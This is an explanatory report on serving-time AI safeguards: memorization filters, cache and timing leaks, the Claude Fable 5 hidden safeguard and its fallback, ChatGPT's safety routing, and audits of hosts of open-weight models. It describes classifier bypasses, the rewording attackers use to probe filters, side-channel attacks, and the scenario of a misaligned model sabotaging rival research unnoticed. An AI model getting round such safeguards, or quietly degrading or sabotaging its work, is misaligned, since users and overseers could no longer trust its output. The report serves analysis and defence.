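| Approach | What it hides from users | What it hides from someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at serving time | Verbatim passages, but its behaviour can reveal what it contains | Nothing |
| Removal before training | The removed text, if near-copies are gone too | The same |
| Private training | Most of the influence of any one record, depending on ε | The same |

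None of them hides the data from the developer who collected it. With a filter, the host also holds fingerprints of the training data, even if another company trained the model. A thief who copied the fingerprints could test any number of texts against them without querying the service.

### The case for filters

The filter described in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* is guaranteed to block exact copies of training data, but slightly altered copies get through even when users write ordinary prompts. The paper therefore calls such defences necessary but not sufficient. Combining filters with safety training also leaves gaps. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long near-verbatim passages from four commercial models despite their safeguards.

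A filter is also quick to change. If someone complains that the assistant repeats their text, the host can add that text to the filter the same day, while removing it from the weights could require retraining. Copilot's filter affects few suggestions, since GitHub says matches make up less than 1% of them. Business customers also had a legal reason to use the filter, because GitHub at first promised to indemnify them only if they blocked matches. It later extended the promise to customers who allow matches and see where the code came from.

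The privacy problem depends mostly on what the filter contains. The filter can reveal private training records if it lists them, but it reveals little if it lists only public text.

### Copilot's filter today

Copilot still has a filter, but the index it uses is now clearly separate from the training data. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced an updated version that compares each suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public code on GitHub.com. GitHub refreshes the index every few months and excludes private repositories, according to its current documentation. In most Copilot products, users can still choose to block matching suggestions, and GitHub confirms that this covers near matches.

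A match today therefore shows that similar code was on GitHub when the index was last refreshed, not that any model trained on it. Repeating the 2023 test would probably reveal the date of that refresh, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. The index still creates some exposure because it can match code that its owner has since deleted.

GitHub now shows users who allow matches the address of the matching file and its licence, if it has one.

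The block setting does not apply to Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks by itself and only marks matches in its logs, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). GitHub also announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that on April 24 it would start training on prompts, outputs and code snippets from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out.

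The filter's index of public repositories does not cover private code that enters training this way, so the filter can neither reveal that code nor stop a model from repeating it. Adding the code to the filter would reduce verbatim copying but recreate the leak that Debenedetti and colleagues described.

When a filter in Google's Gemini stops an answer, the developer receives the reason "RECITATION", which according to Google's *Troubleshooting guide* means that the output may resemble "certain data". The developer can therefore tell whether the filter blocked a text or the model was not going to write it.

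The label's connection to training is less clear. In 2024 a developer, Martin_Phee, reported in *RECITATION just started out the blue* a sudden run of these errors while processing freely available documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. A forum reply linked the label to copyrighted sources in the model's training data. If that is right, each label is a clue to what Google trained on, but one forum reply is weak evidence.

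### Leaks through caches and response times

The clearest recent evidence of leaks from deployed services concerns users' prompts, which leak through features that make answers faster or cheaper. With prompt caching, the host saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If users share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

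Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three hosts in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. One account played the victim and another looked for traces of the victim's prompts:

| Host | Direct access | Through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every probe reported reused text |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Average wait fell from 0.43 to 0.39 seconds |
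| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of probes reported reused text |

The hosts keep different customers' caches apart, but OpenRouter sends its users' requests through its own accounts, so they all look like one customer to the hosts. Users no longer shared a cache when they supplied their own account keys. For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence of sharing was a response field showing how much text came from the cache, and timing alone was too noisy to reveal it.

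Fahey tested only one model per host, used random text as prompts, and did not reconstruct anyone's real prompt. The result still illustrates a safeguard that worked when Fahey contacted each host directly and failed when requests went through another company's service. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey received no further response after giving it access to the code.

Encrypted connections can also leak information. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed for 28 models that someone watching the network can often identify the topic of a chat from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists related attacks from 2024, including one that reconstructed many answers from token lengths and one that used timing differences from speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster.

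For the pharmacy, such an attack might let anyone on the same network learn that a customer is asking about a particular illness. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced protections, and there was no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Cache leaks are harder to fix without losing the computation that caching saves. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found sensitive content in 19% to 27% of prompts in collections of real conversations, and cites earlier work in which up to 30% of requests began with the same text as another user's request. Giving each user a separate cache stops leaks between users, but the host must then reprocess shared text, such as a common system prompt, for each user. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising response times only when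 requests look like probing. This preserves most of the benefit of caching for ordinary users, but it protects them only if the host recognises the attacker in time.

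## Hidden and visible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT

Copilot's users knew that a filter existed and could switch it off. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It made the model less useful to people building their own large language models. AI researchers protested, and a day later Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible.

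### Visible fallback and hidden interventions

Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in the serving stack, to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains how the cybersecurity safeguard works. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the outputs of both determine whether to block them. In the Claude apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Anthropic handled flagged requests about biology and chemistry the same way, along with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

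The safeguard against language model development worked differently, according to the original passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and the intervention would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to the model. The passage leaves open which of these methods Anthropic used at launch.

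Some news coverage, such as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrongly describes the hidden safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original passage explicitly ruled out. The difference matters for safety because Opus 4.8 had its own published tests, while a modified Fable 5 was a new configuration.

Anthropic described the visible safeguards at length in its launch announcement but did not mention the hidden one. It also wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without any fallback. Those sessions included the ones under the hidden safeguard, which involved no fallback but was meant to make the model perform worse.

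Anthropic replaced the original passage in the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a changelog, so the exact wording is now available mainly in quotations, including a long one by Willison (2026).

### How many requests the safeguards affected

Anthropic estimated that the hidden interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's figure for the visible safeguards was under 5% of sessions.

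These percentages measure different things. A session counts if even one of its many possible requests is flagged. If one request in 1,000 triggered a fallback, independently of the others, 4.9% of sessions with 50 requests would include at least one fallback. Per request, the visible safeguards may therefore have been only a few times as common as the hidden one.

The 0.03% figure is an average over all traffic, so it also does not show how much the safeguard affected the organizations it applied to. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, it would have applied to roughly 30% of their requests, and if they sent 1%, to about 3%. Anthropic published neither their share of traffic nor the share of their requests affected, but 0.03% was clearly the wrong measure of the effect on a laboratory that trains language models.

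### Why Anthropic restricted these requests

Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical restriction also works on those most willing to break the terms. After the protests, a spokesperson added a national security reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the argument that the United States and its allies have better chips and better software for running them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up.

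Critics objected to the restriction itself as well as its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about accelerating AI should stop using its own best model for frontier development and let everyone else use it. Interconnects described the measure as protecting Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Making the safeguard visible does not address either objection. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

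### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic chose secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who is blocked learns that the wording failed and can keep changing it until a request gets through. To prevent this, the host has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal which attempts failed, so it can be narrower.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and the requests the host wants to stop score at least 0.8. Attackers who see the blocks learn to lower their score by up to 0.3 through rewording, so the host has to lower its blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. If 0.1% of harmless requests score above 0.8 and 1% score above 0.5, the lower threshold blocks ten times as many harmless requests. If the safeguard is hidden, attackers don't know they need to reword anything, and the threshold can stay at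 0.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin in the visible cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately set to trigger on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only behaviour that is unlikely to be dangerous.

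Events soon after the launch gave this argument some support. By June 12, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. People therefore probed the visible classifiers within days of the launch, but the capabilities they reached were within the margin.

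The argument is weaker for the people the hidden safeguard was meant to stop. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its public system card and kept only the individual interventions secret. A rival laboratory that read the card would know to check Claude's work on training code, and it would have the staff and comparison models to do so. Checking takes time, so the secrecy still offered some protection. But a student or small research group would find checking much harder, so the secrecy probably misled them more than it misled a determined competitor.

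### A restriction that looks like a model error

Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. When an intervention is hidden, users cannot tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary mistake.

Suppose Fable 5 normally fails at 20% of difficult tasks in distributed training, which spreads the training of a model over many chips, and the safeguard raises this to 40%. An engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the safeguard applied to a particular request. If the answer turns out to be wrong, that chance becomes

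0.3·0.4 / (0.3·0.4 + 0.7·0.2) = 0.12/0.26 ≈ 46%

If the answer is right, the chance falls to 24%. Either way, the engineer can't be sure. Comparing many answers would help, but that requires access to an unrestricted version or a good record of how that version behaves.

Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic tracked the distress as a possible welfare concern, and the version it launched did not increase the signs of it. Anthropic does not report how often that version produced wrong answers, or whether it tended to give less help or subtly worse help. Subtly worse help would be more harmful, because someone may build on an error for weeks before finding it.

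A hidden safeguard can do more damage than a visible one even with far fewer false positives, if each mistake takes users much longer to deal with. Suppose a narrow hidden safeguard wrongly affects 3 in 10,000 requests, and each time the user spends eight hours searching for a bug. Users lose 24 hours in total. If a visible safeguard wrongly blocks 30 in 10,000 requests, and users spend ten minutes sending each one to another model, they lose 5 hours.

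The hidden safeguard could also have undermined another of Anthropic's safety arguments. Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned Claude might sabotage research at other AI developers. Anthropic can monitor these customers much less closely than its own staff, but it expects these developers would probably notice serious sabotage through the model's visible reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If Anthropic made the model perform badly on their research without telling them, clumsy work would be a less useful warning sign of sabotage.

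Interconnects bases the objection on trust. It considers a model misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notice, and argues that a later system could go further and quietly manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe, though it stresses that Anthropic had not done this. Users can check a refusal against their request, but hidden interference gives them reason to doubt even the answers it did not affect.

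### The switch to visible fallback

On June 10, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. The restriction stayed in place. Under the new rules, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about developing frontier language models, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic expected the visible version to block more harmless requests than the hidden one, as its argument about margins implies.

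What people see depends on how they reach the model. The revised system card from Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice.
- On the programming interface, the default is to block the request and return a reason with a category. Developers can instead opt in to automatic fallback, which the response then records.
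- Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and record an event each time.

In the second case, a block that is visible to the application builder can still be hidden from the user. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier examples built its assistant on Fable 5, the chain's software would receive the reason for a block. The customer would see only what the chain chose to show, which could be an answer from a different model without any explanation.

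The US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality quickly enough. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that in the meantime it trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

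Users can report a safeguard's mistakes when they can see them. Interconnects noted on launch day that examples of oversensitive cybersecurity and biology filters were already spreading online. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. According to Anthropic, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5. Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer cybersecurity false positives at launch than Fable 5 did, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic would probably have loosened some of these filters even without complaints. But users cannot report an intervention they never learn of, so the host would have to find a hidden safeguard's false positives alone.

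### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint nine months earlier, in September 2025, when it began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. The router could send messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle them with more care. It could do this even if the user had chosen another model, such as GPT-4o, which many people preferred for its warmer tone.

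The router chose a model separately for each message. Someone could discuss a recipe with GPT-4o, mention feeling hopeless, get one reply from the other model, and return to GPT-4o for the next question. Users noticed the change in tone and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system publicly and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI later added a label under the reply.

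Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect something. It also depends on the serving stack to give the model correct information about itself, because a language model cannot reliably determine which model it is. A label avoids both problems and lets users compare the two models' replies and decide whether they want the switch.

OpenAI wanted to give a better answer to a person who might be in distress, while Anthropic wanted to give a less useful answer to a person who might be building a competing model. That makes OpenAI's hidden routing easier to defend. However, the ChatGPT user may also have an interest in knowing that the software classified their message as a sign of crisis, especially if it did so wrongly.

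Like Fable 5's visible fallback, ChatGPT's router passed a message to another complete model. Before the label was added, most users could not see this switch, but the router did not modify the model they had chosen. Whether a safeguard switches models or modifies the chosen one affects which safety tests still apply.

### Which test results carry over

If a router passes a request on with probability f, the chance of a harmful answer is

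h = (1 − f)·h₁ + f·h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the rates for the two models on that request. If the first model gives a harmful answer 4% of the time and the second 2%, a router that switches half the time gives 3%. Whatever the router does, the result lies between the two tested rates. Anthropic relies on the same idea when it describes the behaviour of Fable 5 as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

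A modified model has no such limit. The steering experiments showed that even a vector with an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic expected its hidden interventions to make Claude less effective at developing frontier language models and to have minimal other effects. The first version of the card had a footnote on the alignment of models with these safeguards, but Anthropic removed it as no longer relevant. The published evidence on the visible version is more extensive.

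Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5 without the additional safeguards. It then ran a smaller set on Fable 5 with the misuse classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 active. In about 440 investigations, another model, with its safety training removed, simulated a user seeking harmful help. More than half of the conversations fell back to Opus at some point, and Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. In describing these tests, Anthropic mentions the classifiers and fallback but none of the methods listed for the hidden safeguard.

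The mixture argument is also weaker in long conversations. In a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Opus 4.8 would then continue a task that a stronger model had begun, rather than one it had handled from the start. Anthropic concluded from such high flagging rates that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, but did not report separate scores for the two models combined. In other cybersecurity tests, where flagged responses were blocked instead of passed to Opus, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress, so the turns before a flag may contribute little to the task.

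The performance lost to fallback is easier to measure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 with its safeguards 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 80.0%, so the safeguards made almost no difference. Customers can use these figures to decide whether the restricted model is worth its price. A host could publish the same figures for a hidden intervention, but attackers would then know which tasks to check.

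### Compared with a refusal in the weights

Anthropic could instead have trained Fable 5 to refuse requests about frontier model development. It already trains its models to decline some dangerous requests and uses classifiers as an additional layer. The approaches differ as follows:

| Safeguard | Who can notice it | Who can test it before release | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden modification while serving | The host; users only by comparing answers | The host and any testers it tells | At once, without users knowing |
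| Visible fallback to another model | The user or the application builder | The host and invited testers | Within days or weeks |
| ChatGPT's routing before the label | Users who asked or recognised the change in tone | The host and any testers it tells | At once, without a notice |
| Refusal trained into the weights | Anyone who receives the refusal | Anyone with early access to the model | After more training and new safety tests |

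The last row assumes an open refusal. A developer could also train a model to give deliberately poor answers on some topics, which would be as hard for users to recognise as the hidden safeguard. But this behaviour would be present whenever someone ran the weights, so an outside tester with a copy could study it. To study a safeguard in the serving stack, testers need access to the service that users get.

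Invited outsiders tested Fable 5's visible classifiers before launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results are useful evidence about the classifiers of early June, but Anthropic replaced one of those classifiers within weeks. Test results for serving-time safeguards go out of date because the safeguards can be repaired so quickly.

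Another practical advantage of serving-time safeguards is that they can vary by user. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but it helps vetted cybersecurity teams with work that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. Training a refusal into those weights would have hindered these teams too, unless Anthropic maintained a second model for them.

However, this protection no longer applies if the weights leave the host's servers. Anthropic considers it possible that a well-resourced state could obtain Mythos 5's biology capabilities without any safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, and calls the chance that a determined attempt would succeed "significant". Refusals trained into the model would remain in the stolen weights, although the thief could remove them with some fine-tuning.

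These safeguards reduce users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, including business customers' traffic and requests made through other companies' platforms. It uses the records to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. Anthropic promises not to train on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A trained refusal does not require these records, though a host might want them to find out where the refusal fails.

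### Adapters switched on for a single request

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the third method in the original passage, falls between training and serving. In its best-known form, low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes a table of weights W and trains two much smaller tables, A and B. The layer then computes

W·x + B·(A·x)

for its input x. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With A reduced to 8 rows and B to 8 columns, the two tables together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The pair is called an adapter.

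The developer trains an adapter in advance with examples and gradients, as in any fine-tuning. But the host can keep the adapter in memory and apply it only to requests that a classifier flags. Unflagged requests run on the original weights.

Permanently adding the adapter's product B·A to the weights W would give exactly the same answers as switching the adapter on for a request. The two methods differ in who receives the changed behaviour and when. Merging produces a fine-tuned model, so everyone who uses or downloads it gets the change. A switched adapter is part of the serving stack, because its effect does not last beyond the request.

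As with selective steering, the host has to test both the adapter and the rule that selects it. A host that can freely combine five adapters has 32 possible configurations, including the base model.

Differential privacy in the base model's training does not cover the adapter's training examples or a reward model that the host adds later. An auditor who inspects only the base weights will miss the adapter, even though training produced the behaviour that the user sees.

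## Open-weight models served by other companies: what an outside auditor can detect

Anthropic controls both Claude's weights and the safeguards around them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model with its own safeguards or with none. If the host publishes nothing like Anthropic's system card, customers have to work out from the model's answers what they are getting.

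### What travels with the weights

A company that hosts an open-weight model gets the behavior trained into it, including refusals and unwanted behavior such as political censorship. A differential privacy guarantee from private training also still holds. System prompts, filters, rerankers and noise added to each answer are not part of the weights, so they are missing unless the new host rebuilds them.

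OpenAI tells businesses in its *gpt-oss model card* that they will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own service when they use its open models. It adds that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke the attackers' access. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the surrounding system. None of the open models in the test showed signs of a working safety filter.

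Suppose the pharmacy chain moves its assistant to a cheaper host. The model alone gives harmful answers to 8% of dangerous requests. The developer's filter stops nine in ten of those answers, so the rate in a safety evaluation of the developer's service is 0.8%. On a new host without the filter, the rate returns to 8%. The published 0.8% does not show how much of the safety came from the weights rather than the filter.

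Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the model themselves. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on rented processors with the developer's recommended settings and system prompt. It then reproduced one of the developer's benchmark results to rule out configuration errors.

The weights may not be available when a model is released. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Until the weights are published, an auditor without early access to them can test only the developer's service.

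### Ordinary settings also change refusals

Even a test of the bare weights holds only for the settings used. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They measured separately how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones (d′) and how reluctant it is to refuse (c). With Φ as the cumulative bell curve, the refusal rates are

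dangerous requests: Φ(d′/2 − c), harmless requests: Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this drop in c would raise refusals of dangerous requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The shift was in the same direction for all 13 models, though Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three of them on only 28 to 30 requests.

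Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, also affects whether it refuses a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only the temperature and the random seed on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The decision to refuse was highly unstable for 7% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model.

### Comparing batches of answers

Most audits of hosts look for fraud, in which a host charges for one model and secretly serves a cheaper one, such as a quantized copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect this.

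Asking a model what it is did not work, because the answers gave the model's family but almost never its size or quantization, and a system prompt could change the answer to Llama. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals by their writing were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks barely distinguished the two either, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its quantized copy 77.8%.

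A more careful test, maximum mean discrepancy, needs only text from the host and a set of answers from the genuine model. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and calculates

agreement within the host's answers + agreement within the reference answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

If answers from the same source agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 17, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It should be near 0 for identical models. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

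With smaller models, this test detected full replacement by a quantized copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but when only 20% of answers came from the quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the test's allowed false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also note that the measured distance can be large even for a reputable host, because different serving software produces slightly different text, and they conclude that such results cannot be fully trusted.

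### Ranking each answer against local ones

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor collects one answer from the host for each of 100 ordinary prompts. The auditor runs the genuine model locally to generate 100 answers to each prompt, then uses it to score every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, on a logarithmic scale.

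If the host runs the same model with the same settings, each of its answers is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of local answers. About ten of the host's 100 answers should therefore fall in each tenth of the ranking. The test flags the host if the positions are spread too unevenly.

The auditor needs the weights, enough hardware for 10,000 local answers, and the host's decoding settings. This table shows detection rates averaged over every share of altered answers from 0% to 100%:

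| Change by the host | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 5% to 13% |
| 4-bit weights | 39% to 64% |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 86% to 90% |

The test is designed to flag about 5% of honest hosts, so a 5% flag rate means it has detected nothing. When Zhu and colleagues moved the genuine models to a different type of processor, the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials. Among commercial hosts, it flagged two Llama services in 96% and 99% of trials, a Mistral service in 19%, and a Gemma service in 31%.

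The result for hidden prompts is encouraging for a safety auditor, because a hidden prompt can affect every answer. But a flag shows only that the service differs from the auditor's local copy, and the cause could be a cheaper model, a hidden prompt or different software. The test also detects a changed temperature. Zhu and colleagues consider this desirable when users are supposed to control that setting.

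### Counting unusual answers

Honest hosts use different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such choices as legitimate and looks for individual answers that another model probably wrote.

Their test starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Each answer gets the score

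z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer with a total of 50, an expected value of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 4, which is very unusual for the genuine model. The audit has three steps:

1. Collect one answer to each of 200 prompts and score them all with a local copy of the model.
2. Find the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the host if there are too many.

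To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. For each setting, they found the number of unusual answers that no more than 5% of honest audits would exceed, then used the largest of these numbers. The limits ranged from 5 to 8 unusual answers out of 200.

The auditor needs a copy of the model's weights but needs only text from the host. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one processor, not counting calibration.

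Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers. They tested false alarms on 26 hosted services that they classed as honest, 17 running Qwen3.8-27B and nine running Gemma-4-31B. To measure detection, they mixed answers from six substitute models into genuine ones. The table shows results for the main substitute for each model when it wrote 10% of the answers:

| Model and maximum answer length | Highest false-alarm rate, 200 requests | Detected, 200 requests | Detected, 400 requests |
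|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the test detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. It did worst on an older Qwen release on the developer's own platform, detecting it at most 7% of the time with long answers, even when that release produced a quarter of them. Two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, detected nothing on short answers once Mei and colleagues calibrated them to the same range of legitimate settings.

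The false-alarm rates depend on how Mei and colleagues identified honest hosts. They relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. A host that secretly steered every answer could have passed this screening, and if the test then failed to flag it, that miss would have counted as a correct result.

### Steering that affects every answer

The second step is designed to remove shifts that affect all answers. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new system prompt raises every score by 2. About 32 of 200 answers would then score above 3, but fewer than one would if adjusting the temperature brought the average back to 0. If a host instead replaces 20 of the 200 answers with ones that score 5, the average rises by only 0.5, and those 20 still stand out after the adjustment.

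So the test may well pass a host that steers every answer, though it did flag some hosts that changed all their answers. Mei and colleagues separately examined two services whose hosts openly add their own system prompts. The test flagged the Qwen service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, and the Gemma service in 0.4% with short answers and 52.5% with long ones. The Gemma host also used 4-bit weights and ignored the temperature setting, and the test flagged three similar Gemma services without a documented prompt in 2% to 36% of audits with long answers. The prompt may therefore explain only part of the 52.5%.

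The test thus misses uniform changes that a different temperature can largely offset or whose effects stay within the range of the legitimate settings, but it can catch stronger ones. The flags on the Qwen service are false alarms if the auditor is checking for a cheaper substitute model and correct detections if the auditor is checking for steering, and the test result looks the same in both cases.

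Mei and colleagues did not test rerankers, filters or steering vectors. Best-of-N would probably be hard to detect, because the base model wrote every answer. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.13% of answers score above 3, and best-of-16 can raise that share to at most about 2.2%. Even a reward model that always favored unusual answers would yield only about four answers above 3 in 200, below the limits of 5 to 8. Real scores may include more extreme values, so this estimate is rough.

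Another gap is that Mei and colleagues used prompts from everyday conversations, programming and mathematics. These would rarely trigger a filter against dangerous requests, so a host could remove every such filter and still pass the test.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents another audit method, which leaves out changes to temperature, decoding and reasoning effort because they bring the host no extra profit when customers pay per token. That makes sense for detecting fraud, but a safety auditor has to consider any change that affects refusals, profitable or not.

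Narrowing the range of legitimate settings would cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the range, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. If a host published its exact settings instead, auditors could compare its answers with those of a local copy that uses the same settings.

For many customers, a direct safety test would be more useful. The pharmacy could send dangerous requests to the new host and to a local copy of the model, then compare the refusals. This would show whether the two respond differently, but not why. Cai and colleagues note that a host can recognise published test questions and send them to a better model, so the pharmacy should write some of its own.

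### What more access would reveal

All three tests rely on a reference copy of the model. Auditors can run their own copy when the weights are published, but not for closed models such as Claude. A single data-centre processor was enough to score answers from the 27- and 31-billion-parameter models, but larger models need more hardware.

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the host's system gave to each token, make the comparison much more sensitive. In the earlier ibuprofen example, guided decoding raised the probability of "Ask" from 50% to 90%. An auditor can detect this from one request that returns log-probabilities, but needs many answers if the host returns only text. Hidden prompts and steering vectors also change the log-probabilities, but best-of-N does not, because each candidate keeps the probabilities the base model gave it.

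In March 2025, seven of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned log-probabilities, and none gave more than 20 per token. Such limits can weaken detection. When Mei and colleagues restricted their own scoring to the 20 likeliest tokens, detection on long Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%. Log-probabilities also vary slightly with software and hardware, and a dishonest host could report the values it computed before steering.

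Hardware attestation doesn't depend on the host's honesty in the same way. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, which produces a signed record of the code and weights loaded there. A customer can compare this record with published fingerprints. In tests by Cai and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this protection reduced total throughput by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The wait for the first token rose by 9–16%.

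| Access | Changes it can reveal | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and a reference copy | Substitution and strong steering | Mild steering, and the cause of a difference | Local hardware and a few hundred requests |
| Log-probabilities as well | Guided decoding, steering vectors and hidden prompts | Reranking, filters and false reports | The host has to return them |
| Hardware attestation | Any change to the attested code or weights | Anything that runs outside the protected area | 3% to 16% in speed, special hardware and a cooperative host |

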